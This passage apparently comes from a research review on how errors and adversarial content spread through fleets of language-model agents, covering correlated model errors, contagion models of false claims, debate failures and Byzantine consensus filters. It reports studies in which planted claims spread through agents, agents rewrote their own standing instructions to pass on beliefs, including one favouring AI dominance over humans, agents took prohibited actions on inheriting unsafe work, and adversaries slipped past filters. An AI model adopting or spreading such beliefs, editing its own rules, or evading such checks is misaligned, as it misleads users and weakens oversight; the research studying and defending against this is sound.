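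The experiment provides little evidence about whether the models failed independently. Gemini and Qwen were never wrong together, whereas independent failures would have produced about three shared errors. But all of Gemini's mistakes concerned one substance and all of Qwen's concerned three others. With only seven substances, such a lack of overlap would occur by chance more than half the time. When the researchers counted each substance as one trial instead of ten, the estimates became too wide to separate the vote from the best model.

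Their common-cause calculation probably also understates the risk. It applies the shared fraction to the strongest agent's failure probability, which was close to zero, so even a fraction of 100% changed the results very little. But a cause that affects only the two weaker agents is enough to give a wrong answer the majority.

### Whether different models restore independence

Developers often mix models to address the problem of shared weights. The evidence suggests that this reduces correlation, since Bhardwaj et al. and Nogueira et al. both found less overlap between different models than between copies of the same model. But the evidence doesn't support treating different models as independent.

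*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

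Random choice is a weak baseline because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other models' behaviour to estimate how likely each wrong answer was. Pairs still shared more failures than this estimate predicted.

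Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected the models' responses to open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller a file-compression program could make two models' responses by compressing them together, which works better when the texts share patterns. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they found that excess shared failure was about half as large among the most different pairs (0.086) as among the most similar (0.167), on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Similarity in meaning, a more common measure, showed almost no such trend. Developers may therefore choose better by measuring how models differ than by relying on company names, although even the most different pairs failed together more often, on average, than expected by chance.

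It is less clear whether better models will make the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The measures differ, which may explain part of the disagreement. The few multiple-choice questions that accurate models get wrong may contain an especially misleading option or an error in the answer key, whereas code can fail in many more ways. Both studies mostly used models that are now well behind the best.

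Votes among different models show how little independence remains:

- In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models provided as much information as about 1.6 independent ones.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), whose title summarises its result, studied panels of models that grade other models' answers. Established methods for combining the grades did not make up for the correlation.
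- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The Colombian result is especially striking because a majority of 15 independent models would be right more than 99% of the time even if each model were right only 80% of the time.

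Correlated errors also make agents less reliable at checking each other's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest when the grader and the graded model came from the same company or family. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent it reviews is therefore likely to miss many of that agent's mistakes.

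Mixing models can also lower performance. In the comparison of fleet structures by researchers at Google and MIT, centralised fleets with mixed models scored well below fleets made up entirely of the stronger model. A mixture makes most sense when nobody knows which model is most reliable for the job, since a vote protects against picking a bad one. If one model is clearly better, a developer may gain more from checks that don't depend on a language model, such as Carlini's use of GCC.

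## How errors spread through text messages between agents

Agents built on the same model can fail together without exchanging messages. When they communicate, an error can also pass from one agent to others that would not have made it themselves.

### What a signal can carry

The Bristol robots' signals revealed little more than the presence of other robots. Each robot reacted to them according to rules programmed in advance, which a misleading signal could not change.

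A text message can contain a false premise, a reason to believe it and an instruction to act on it. The receiving agent has no fixed list of permitted reactions. The same model reads the message, judges whether it is true and decides what to do next, so a convincing error can affect every later step. Developers can label a message as coming from another agent, but the model still has to decide how much the label matters.

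Unlike a robot's signal, an agent's message can also remain in another agent's context or in a shared file after the sender has stopped, and other agents may already have based work on it. If a recipient repeats a claim from the message in its own words, the next reader receives it from an agent that seems to be working normally.

### A threshold for spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a false claim much like an epidemic. Each agent *i* has a probability, s_i(t), of having adopted the claim by round *t*. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it doesn't count.

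The model has three other parts:

- **β** is the transmission probability, the chance that one agent's message makes a recipient adopt the claim in a given round.
- **δ** is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round because it corrects itself, checks an outside source or simply forgets.
- **A** is the message graph, a grid of ones and zeros in which a_ij is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output.

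An agent without the claim stays free of it only if every message it reads fails to convince it. Its probability of holding the claim in the next round is therefore

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

The first term is the probability that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the probability that it did not hold the claim and picked it up from at least one other agent.

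While few agents hold the claim, an agent is unlikely to receive it from two others at once, and the formula reduces to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] · s(t)

Here s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves that list unchanged. In a group where messages can circulate, each round multiplies the spread by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). The quantity ρ(A), called the spectral radius, is the size of the largest eigenvalue of *A* and measures how strongly the message graph lets a claim circulate. The claim spreads at first if the multiplier is above 1, which means

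βρ(A) > δ

In a fully connected group of *n* agents, each agent reads messages from the other *n* − 1. If all agents are equally likely to hold the claim, adding up the influence of the other agents multiplies that probability by *n* − 1, so ρ(A) = *n* − 1. In a star, where a hub exchanges messages with *n* − 1 workers that don't contact each other, ρ(A) is only √(*n* − 1).

For a fully connected group of five, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. Since ρ(A) is 4, βρ(A) is 1.48, which is about 59 times δ. The early multiplier is 0.975 + 1.48, or about 2.5. If one of the five agents starts with the claim, the full formula gives an expected coverage of 49% after one round, 78% after two, 92% after three and 96% after four, with growth slowing only because few agents do not yet hold the claim.

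Better recovery alone could not prevent the early growth in this case, because δ would have to exceed 1.48 and a probability cannot exceed 1. The transmission probability would also have to fall. With δ at 0.025, it would have to be below 0.00625, meaning that fewer than one message in 160 convinced its reader.

The threshold also implies that a claim spreads more easily in a larger fully connected group if β stays the same. But β may be lower in a larger group, because an agent that reads 99 messages probably pays less attention to each one than an agent that reads four. The estimates from five agents therefore can't be applied directly to a fleet of 100.

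### How far a codeword travelled

Xie and colleagues obtained these estimates from groups of five agents that exchanged messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each message graph. In each trial, they introduced a random codeword at one position and measured coverage, the share of agents whose output contained the exact codeword.

| Message graph | Who reads whom | β | δ | Final coverage |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
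| Centralised | The hub and each worker read each other | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| Decentralised | Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| Layered | Each agent reads only the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 |
| Layered, with some return messages | As above, but some agents also read the one after them | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.82 |

The codeword spread more slowly in the decentralised group than in the centralised one but still reached almost every agent. A slower spread gives someone more time to notice an error and intervene. Every agent could reach every other, as in most tests of decentralised fleets.

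On average, the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the layered group, even though that group can't exceed the threshold. Its messages travel in one direction and never return, so ρ(A) is zero and βρ(A) can't exceed δ. The threshold concerns whether a claim keeps multiplying as it circulates, but a claim needs to be passed on only four times to get through a chain of five agents. Developers therefore can't assume a short chain is safe just because it falls below the threshold. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

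The estimates have other weaknesses. Each pair of values comes from a curve fitted to only four points. More importantly, the codeword had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to correct it. The low values of δ show that agents seldom dropped a harmless string of characters, which is weak evidence about how often they would correct a mistake.

### False claims with consequences

Xie and colleagues also tested claims that could affect the work. In one test, they gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They used six common frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it by the end. The groups included agents assigned to review the others' work, so reviewers did not reliably stop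 the error. However, the notice was part of the first agent's own instructions, which probably gave it more authority than an ordinary message.

In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, coverage reached 100% when the coordinator received the false claim, but only 10% and 16% when a worker received it. A coordinator can therefore protect the other workers from one worker's mistake, but only if it doesn't accept the mistake itself. Most experiments with faulty agents leave out misled coordinators, and these results are some of the clearest evidence on them.

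The agents were much better at rejecting a false claim when it arrived as a plain message with no supporting context. In most settings, such a claim affected the final result in at most 12% of runs. The main exception was one framework on multi-step logic and calculation problems, at 47%. When the researchers made the claim seem trustworthy, it affected 77% to 100% of final results in five of the six frameworks and 32% to 52% in the other. Whether an error spreads therefore depends heavily on how credible the message seems, and an honest mistake by a competent agent may seem very credible.

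Fitting the model to the runs with false claims gave recovery rates between 0 and 0.02. In two other sets of runs, without the researchers' system for tracing and blocking claims, the rates were 0.08 and 0.10. Low recovery was therefore not just an effect of using a meaningless codeword. But many of these claims had been deliberately made more convincing, so the rates for ordinary mistakes could be higher.

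### Debates that keep a wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) study ordinary mistakes. They ran 7,300 tasks, including finance, medical, ethics and programming questions, with groups of usually three, five or seven agents. In most tasks, the agents answered separately in the first round, then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence before revising their own. Debates lasted at most five rounds.

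Of the 3,543 tasks that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had gone beyond one round of debate. The researchers used language models to label what went wrong in each of these debates and checked the labels against human judgments. A debate could fail in more than one way. In 94.9%, the group failed to correct an error or to keep a correction. In 83.4%, it reached agreement badly, for example by settling on an answer without checking it. Mistakes in reasoning or in understanding the task occurred in only 43%.

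The 94.9% figure is partly built into the method. A group that discusses a question for several rounds and still gets it wrong has, almost by definition, failed to correct something. Pitre and colleagues therefore also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer, leaving out programming tasks:

| Kind of failure | Debates that ended right | Debates that ended wrong |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Correction | 37% | 94% |
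| Agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reasoning or understanding the task | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Errors in reasoning were equally common in both groups, and 91% of the right debates contained at least one failure. The main difference was whether the agents recovered. The table probably exaggerates this difference, because the labelling model was told that the wrong debates had failed but was not told the outcome of the right ones. The largest gap in the detailed results is harder to explain this way. In 60% of the wrong debates and only 8% of the right ones, agents kept using a mistaken interpretation after a correction or an alternative had appeared.

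Errors were most frequent in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Mistakes in reasoning became less common then, but poor agreement became more common. The agents' average stated confidence also rose, by about 10 points to 89 out of 100 in debates that ended wrong and by about 6 points to 93 in those that ended right. An agent therefore can't learn much from a colleague's confidence about whether an answer is right.

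In terms of the spread model, these groups had a low recovery rate. Groups of seven agents failed about as often as groups of three, and they were more likely to override a member who had been right from the start (18% of debates, compared with 11%). A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 8% of debates with three agents and 2.5% with seven. Changing the agents' roles or adding a supervisor also made no clear difference to the overall failure rate.

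Access to evidence had a much larger effect. On two sets of questions that required combining several facts, letting agents retrieve source material reduced the failure rate from 75% to 36%. With retrieval, an agent can check a claim against a source passage as well as against other agents' opinions.

### When discussion reduces errors

An agent that receives a misleading message can ask the sender what it means and explain why it is wrong, which a robot that receives a misleading flash can't do. One agent did both in the tests with deliberately faulty workers. Agents can therefore correct an error through the same channel that spread it.

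In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, discussion improved the answers overall. Excluding programming tasks, the majority was right in about 39% of debates before discussion, and the final answer was right in about 56%. Discussion corrected a wrong initial majority in 20.7% of debates and replaced a correct one with a wrong answer in 3.6%.

The benefit of discussion varied greatly by subject. Discussion improved the final answer in 56% of all medical debates and worsened it in fewer than 1%. About half of the medical debates included an agent that gave no definite answer at some point, so some of these improvements may have supplied a missing answer rather than corrected a wrong one. In ethics debates, discussion improved the answer in only 3% and worsened it in 12%. The moderator, who chose the final answer when the agents could not agree, may also have caused some of the changes.

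These figures allow a rough comparison with the spread model. About a third of the wrong first majorities were eventually corrected. If these corrections were spread evenly over four rounds of discussion, the recovery rate would be about 10% per round, similar to the highest value that Xie and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because the debate results describe groups rather than individual agents, and some debates ended before the fifth round. Still, it suggests that discussion can have a net benefit even when recovery is low. Slow correction helps when most groups start out wrong and few right answers are lost.

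Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (*Hallucination Cascade*, 2026) also report that answers improved when agents revised one another's text. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general-knowledge topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read all the earlier versions of an answer before writing its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each one from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims the evidence supported less well. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

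Of the claims the researchers tracked, 54.6% were corrected or weakened between one agent and the next, and only 7.3% became worse. Another 15.2% had been right but disappeared or were changed. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Revision seems to have removed many unsupported claims along with some correct ones.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from passing text between agents. The averages that Jamshidi and colleagues report for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B always wrote last in the three-agent chains, so the final answers may have scored better partly because a different model wrote them. Revision probably also accounts for some of the change, since the score was 0.418 for a single answer and 0.371 when one model revised its own answer.

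Neither experiment measures how a healthy group responds to one persistently faulty member. The errors in the debates and chains were the models' ordinary mistakes, and nobody had tried to make them convincing or told an agent to keep repeating them.

### Ideas that agents pass on

An idea spreads further if adopting it also leads an agent to share it. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with six coding agents that shared a workspace and a task list. Each could send private messages to the others, except where the researchers restricted contact. One agent started with instructions to spread a particular belief and could only send messages. The other five started as ordinary coding agents with their own memory files.

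Each agent had 30 turns. A language model then read the five memory files and counted an agent as converted only if its file clearly advocated the belief. Because the researchers had used an automated search to find starting instructions that spread well, the results show what deliberate effort can achieve, not how often beliefs spread by accident.

The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the idea that AI systems should dominate humans. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents turned from its coding tasks to designing software to translate whale calls. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

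The belief was much less likely to spread when the first agent could contact only one colleague, which in turn could contact the rest. It usually stopped at that colleague, though it reached others in some trials. This fits the results for centralised groups, in which a false claim from a worker seldom spread past the coordinator. However, the comparison with direct contact somewhat overstates how much an intermediary protects the group, because the automated search had selected instructions for groups in which the first agent could reach everyone directly.

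In a separate experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues arranged agents in a chain of meetings. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. One of these files contained the agent's standing instructions, which it was allowed to edit. Each converted agent then met a new one.

In tests where the message asked agents to carry out a specific action, 88% of the converted agents added it to their standing instructions. These agents converted the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that saved the message in another file succeeded only 17% of the time, mostly because they did not try to pass it on. A text message can thus lead an agent to rewrite its own rules, which no signal could do to a Bristol robot. This is possible only if the developer lets the agent edit those rules.

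Beliefs also changed as agents retold them. For example, an argument for American dominance became a concern about the computer systems the agents ran on. Some beliefs spread just as well after losing most of their original content. A search for the original wording would miss an error that had changed this way.

More advanced models were generally less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely in the chain experiment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though GPT-5.4 had rejected the belief in AI dominance in the coding team. None of these models is still among the strongest, so the results only roughly indicate how current fleets would behave.

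Resisting a harmful request is also different from stopping harmful work that another agent has begun. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that four model setups took prohibited actions in at most 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40% to 95% of cases when they inherited unsafe work in progress. The experiment did not test whether this behaviour would spread further on its own.

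Agents with no particular task or identity were the easiest to convert, while those with coding work to do often focused on that work and failed to pass the message on. Agents were more suspicious when told that they were talking on a social network. In a simulated social network, messages designed to spread by persuasion alone did not spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that such ideas are a real but currently limited risk.

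The simplest and most effective protection was a short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions. It reduced conversion in the chain experiment to almost zero, and it still worked when the researchers used their automated search to look for messages that could overcome it. They did not test it in the coding team. It may be less useful against ordinary errors, such as a false test result, because these don't contain the request to pass them on that the warning describes.

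In many of the meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the other agent to remove the idea from its standing instructions, so the correction spread through the same kind of message that had spread the idea.

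## Reaching agreement without a leader when some agents are faulty

A fleet without a leader must still agree on some things, such as which version of a file to keep or whether the work is finished. A faulty agent can push the others towards a wrong answer or keep them from agreeing at all. Computer scientists have studied this problem since around 1980, and for ordinary programs they know exactly how many faulty members a group can tolerate. Several of the assumptions behind that result do not hold for language-model agents.

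### The one-third limit

Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), proved that a group of *N* members can be sure of agreeing despite *B* Byzantine ones only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

A group needs at least four members to tolerate one faulty member, and a group of 16 can tolerate five. These limits apply when every member can contact every other and messages are unsigned and arrive within a known time. Agreement here means that the healthy members all record the same value for each member, and that the value they record for a healthy member is the one it sent.

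Three members are too few to tolerate one faulty member. Suppose Z is faulty and tells X that its value is 1, but tells Y that it is 2. When X and Y exchange what they heard, X can't tell whether Z sent different values or Y is misreporting what Z sent. X has to record 1 in case Y is the faulty one and Z is healthy. For the same reason, Y has to record 2. Further messages can't help, because a faulty member can keep its false reports consistent, so the two healthy members end up with different values.

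Adding a fourth member, W, solves the problem. Each healthy member then has three reports of Z's value, one from Z and two from the others. If Z sends 1 to X and W but 2 to Y, all three have two 1s and a 2, and they take the majority. If Z sends three different values, none of them finds a majority and they all use a default. If Z is healthy and W misreports Z's value, X and Y still have two correct reports each. Before Pease and colleagues published this result, engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate one fault.

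*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) derives the limit for larger groups from the three-member case by letting each of the three members stand for a third of the group. If a whole third can be faulty, the same confusion arises as with three members.

Signatures remove this limit. If nobody can alter a signed message unnoticed, Y can show X the 2 that Z signed, which exposes Z. Developers can easily add signatures to agents' messages, but a signature proves only who made a claim, not whether it is true.

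Even a perfect solution guarantees only that the healthy members use the same values. Lamport and colleagues point out that a majority vote gives a reliable result only if all healthy computers produce the same output from the same input. Agents often produce different outputs from the same input, even when they are copies of one model, so a fleet may start out divided even if no agent is faulty.

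### Trimming extreme values

When a group has to choose a number, it is often enough for the members' values to be close to each other. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) presents algorithms for this case. In the simplest, each member collects everyone's values, discards the *B* highest and the *B* lowest, averages the rest and repeats the process with its new value.

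Suppose five healthy agents propose 18, 20, 21, 23 and 28, and two faulty agents send different numbers to different recipients. Here *B* is 2, and seven agents are just enough to reach agreement.

| Faulty agents send | Values left after trimming | New value | Average without trimming |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 and 1 | 18, 20, 21 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| 49 and 50 | 21, 23, 28 | 24.0 | 29.9 |
| 26 and 27 | 21, 23, 26 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

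The healthy agents start 10 apart. With trimming, they are at most 4.3 apart after one round, and further rounds bring them closer. Without trimming, the faulty agents can drive them 14 apart.

In the last row, a faulty value of 26 survives the trimming but does little harm, because it lies between two healthy values. Any faulty value that survives must lie between two healthy ones, because the agent has discarded *B* values above it and *B* below it, and at most *B* − 1 in each group can come from the other faulty agents.

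In a sparse network, where members hear from only some of the others, having enough members does not guarantee agreement. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, found the exact extra condition. For any set of *B* or fewer possibly faulty members, and any two separate groups drawn from the rest, at least one group must have a member that hears from at least *B* + 1 members outside both its own group and the possibly faulty set. Otherwise, each group could treat the few outside values its members receive as faulty and keep its own value forever.

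Every agent therefore needs at least 2*B* + 1 incoming links. A fleet of 100 agents that has to tolerate two faulty ones needs at least 500 links, compared with 9,900 if every agent hears from every other. But not every arrangement of 500 links satisfies the condition, and checking it directly means going through every way of dividing up the network.

### How robot swarms choose between options

Robot swarms usually rely on simpler rules that offer no such guarantee. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017) describes an experiment with 400 Kilobots, small, cheap robots that can signal over about 10 cm. They had to choose the better of two options, much as honeybees choose a nesting site.

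Each robot wandered at random and alternated between signalling its current choice and updating it. It signalled for longer if its choice was better. When updating, it copied the choice of one signalling neighbour picked at random. The better option was therefore signalled for longer and gradually spread to more robots, although no robot counted votes or heard from more than one neighbour at a time.

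The researchers then made about 10% of the robots malfunction by choosing at random instead of learning from others. With the copying rule, fewer than 90% of the swarm settled on the better option on average. Under an alternative rule, a robot that met a neighbour with the opposite choice became undecided, and it made a new choice only after meeting another robot that had one. With this rule, all the working robots chose the better option in just over four minutes. The copying rule was faster, but a single contact with a malfunctioning robot was enough to change a working robot's choice.

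The malfunctioning robots were a mild test, because they chose at random rather than consistently pushing for the worse option, and they made up far less than a third of the swarm. Still, requiring a second contact is a simple protection, and it works because the robots' signals carry no arguments. If agents communicate in text, a single persuasive message might be enough to sway one.

### Agents that fail to agree without any faulty member

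The classical algorithms tell each member how to update its value, but language-model agents usually get a goal and work out the rest themselves. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether such agents could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each healthy agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any result. In each round, every agent sent the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all healthy agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

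With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. The rate also depended heavily on the model, at 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The task is trivial for ordinary code, since a program that makes every agent adopt the lowest starting number would succeed after one exchange. The agents could propose such a rule, but they first had to agree on one.

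In groups with no malicious agents, mentioning that some might be malicious reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate at reaching agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%. Such warnings can still protect agents from harmful messages.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight healthy ones running on Qwen3-14B. Even one sharply reduced the rate of valid agreement. The faulty agents mostly caused the group to run out of time, much as robots with failed motors held back the Bristol swarm. They seldom produced a corrupted result.

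The voting rule may explain some of this stalling. When three or four faulty agents refuse to vote for stopping, all eight healthy agents have to vote for it, so the game continues if even one hesitates. The test was also easier than the classical one, because the faulty agents had to send everyone the same message and the three-member problem arises from conflicting messages. The exact rates are uncertain because the test used only one malicious strategy and 25 runs for each number of faulty agents.

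### Stronger models

The low rates without faulty agents are partly due to the small models used. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, none of them faulty, on a simpler task in which they had to agree on either 0 or 1 by contacting only their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku 69% and Llama 4 Scout 67%.

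Agreement is harder when agents have competing incentives. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents choose between red and blue. Half would earn £0.20 if everyone chose red and £0.15 if everyone chose blue, and the other half had the opposite preference. No agent earned anything unless all 36 chose the same colour. Six open models, most of them from 2024, agreed in 7.6% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, agreed in 72% (129 of 180). It gave up its preferred colour more readily when most of its neighbours had chosen the other one.

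A stronger model can help a lot, but not in every network. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 129 of 150 games across five test conditions but failed all 30 in the sixth. In that condition, the agents could see their neighbours' colours but not exchange messages, and the network consisted of nine groups of four with single links between them. Each group could settle on its own colour and see little reason to change. This network also fails Vaidya and colleagues' condition for tolerating even one faulty agent, because no agent has two contacts outside its group.

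### Filtering numbers before the agents see them

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a trimming filter would help. Their 15 healthy agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and again had to agree on a number between 0 and 50, seeing only the previous round's proposals. Some faulty agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. A fully connected group with 15 healthy members can tolerate up to seven faulty ones under the classical limit.

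In the filtered version, ordinary code removed the highest and lowest proposals before passing the rest to the model. The table shows how often the healthy agents all ended with the same number. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.

| Temperature | No faulty agents, no filter | Two faulty, no filter | Two faulty, filter | Four faulty, no filter | Four faulty, filter |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
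| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials and is unreliable on its own. In another set of tests, which varied only the number of rounds, the success rate for unfiltered groups with two faulty agents ranged from 20% to 70% with no clear pattern. But the difference between filtered and unfiltered groups is much too large and consistent to be chance, and the main experiment, with 30 trials per setting, gave the same result.

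Developers rarely know how many agents are faulty, so Anand and Pappas also tested groups with zero, two or four faulty agents, with the filter set to remove six values from each end. The groups agreed in every trial. Even with no faulty agents, the filter raised the agreement rate from 60% to 100%. Removing 12 of about 15 values leaves each agent with only a few from the middle of the range, so the remaining values differ little.

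The filter worked even with more faulty agents than the classical limit allows. That limit covers the worst possible adversary, but these adversaries pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes. An adversary that proposed numbers within the healthy agents' range could get past it. In a densely but not fully connected network, Vaidya and colleagues' condition held for up to four faulty agents. Up to that number, the healthy agents did well without a filter, and adding one helped little.

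These results show that a filter can work with language models, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply. The proof requires each healthy agent to average the values that remain after filtering, whereas in this experiment the model chose the next number. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after reading another agent's. An agent that averages should move from 60% confidence to a figure between 60% and 80% after reading 80%. The models sometimes went past the other agent's figure or moved away from it. A group of such agents can drift outside the range of its starting opinions even with no faulty member. Having ordinary code calculate the average would restore the guarantee, but the models would then affect the result only through their first proposals.

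### Filtering written answers

Plans, explanations and programs have no highest and lowest values to remove. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace size with judged quality. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent:

1. answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1;
2. reads its neighbours' answers and scores each one itself;
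3. discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own;
4. revises its answer using the rest, then repeats from step 2.

*F* is the number of faulty neighbours the developer wants to tolerate. Every agent needs more than *F* neighbours, or the filter could leave it with nothing to read. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence each sender reports, and a faulty agent can set its own to the maximum.

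Lee and colleagues compared the methods in groups of seven, with *F* set to 3. The table shows the accuracy of the four strongest agents before and after six rounds of messages in fully connected groups. In the first three tests, the other three members were two weaker but honest agents and one adversary. In the last test, all three were adversaries.

| Strong agents' model | Questions | Sender-reported confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
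| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-4o mini | Mathematics (100 problems) | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| GPT-5 | Common sense (30 questions) | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | HMMT 2025, a harder mathematics competition | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The last row is a rare test of a recent top model working with deliberately faulty agents. Three adversaries out of seven is more than the classical limit allows, but that limit applies to a different task, in which a member can check another's private value only by asking other members. A strong model can check a mathematical answer by working through the problem.

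The strong agents would still have done slightly better in all four tests if they had ignored everyone. The weaker agents gained from the messages, rising from 26% to 34% in the first test, for example. Self-Anchored Consensus therefore mainly limits the damage that discussion does to strong agents while helping weaker ones. It also takes 91 model calls to answer one question with seven agents and six rounds. The adversaries only repeated wrong answers from a weak model and did not argue for them, so a persuasive adversary might do more harm.

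The method also depends on agents recognising a good answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. Agents that run the same model are especially likely to give high scores to a mistake they would all make.

A filter could instead look for answers that differ from the rest. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that this fails for freely written reasons, because healthy agents' reasons vary too much. They studied committees that judge whether evidence supports a claim, with adversaries that gave the same verdict as the healthy majority but corrupted the reasoning. A small language model converted each text into a direction, with similar meanings giving similar directions. The filter accepted texts within 0.65 radians of a central one. A tenth of the healthy agents'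 texts were more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while typical attacks were between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away. Any limit loose enough to accept nearly all the healthy agents' texts would also have accepted most of the attacks.

A simpler check based on wording detected between 38% and 80% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of healthy texts. The language-model filter detected at most 8% at the same false-alarm rate. A stricter output format helped even more, reducing the variation among healthy agents about twenty-fold without bringing the attacks any closer to them.

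Developers can therefore make decisions easier to filter by having agents choose from a list or report numbers instead of writing freely. But this can remove information the agents need. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave each of four agents one private fact about the coming week and had them estimate how many workers three jobs would need. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, and none was faulty. They ended close both to each other and to the right answer in 220 of 240 runs when they shared estimates with explanations, but in only 8 when they shared just numbers.

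For some of the jobs, every private fact pointed in the same direction, so the right answer lay outside the range of all the agents' first estimates. A trimming algorithm keeps a group within that range. This protects the group when the healthy agents' estimates lie on both sides of the right answer, but here it would have ruled that answer out.

Programs pose a further problem because a compromise between two solutions may not be a solution. Two correct programs can have no lines in common, and half of one combined with half of the other probably won't run. The same is true of plans that make sense only as a whole. A group can vote on complete proposals instead, but then the details of the voting rule matter. Xu and colleagues found a weakness in their own system's voting rule. Eight healthy agents split five to three for one verdict, and two faulty agents joined the minority to tie the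 vote at five each. The published tie-break rule then gave the minority the win, even though two faulty agents out of ten is well within the classical limit. They fixed the problem by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

### When more than *B* agents are wrong at once

All of these guarantees require that at most *B* agents are faulty. An agent that makes an honest mistake counts as faulty, so a single outdated page can push a group over the limit if enough agents have read it.

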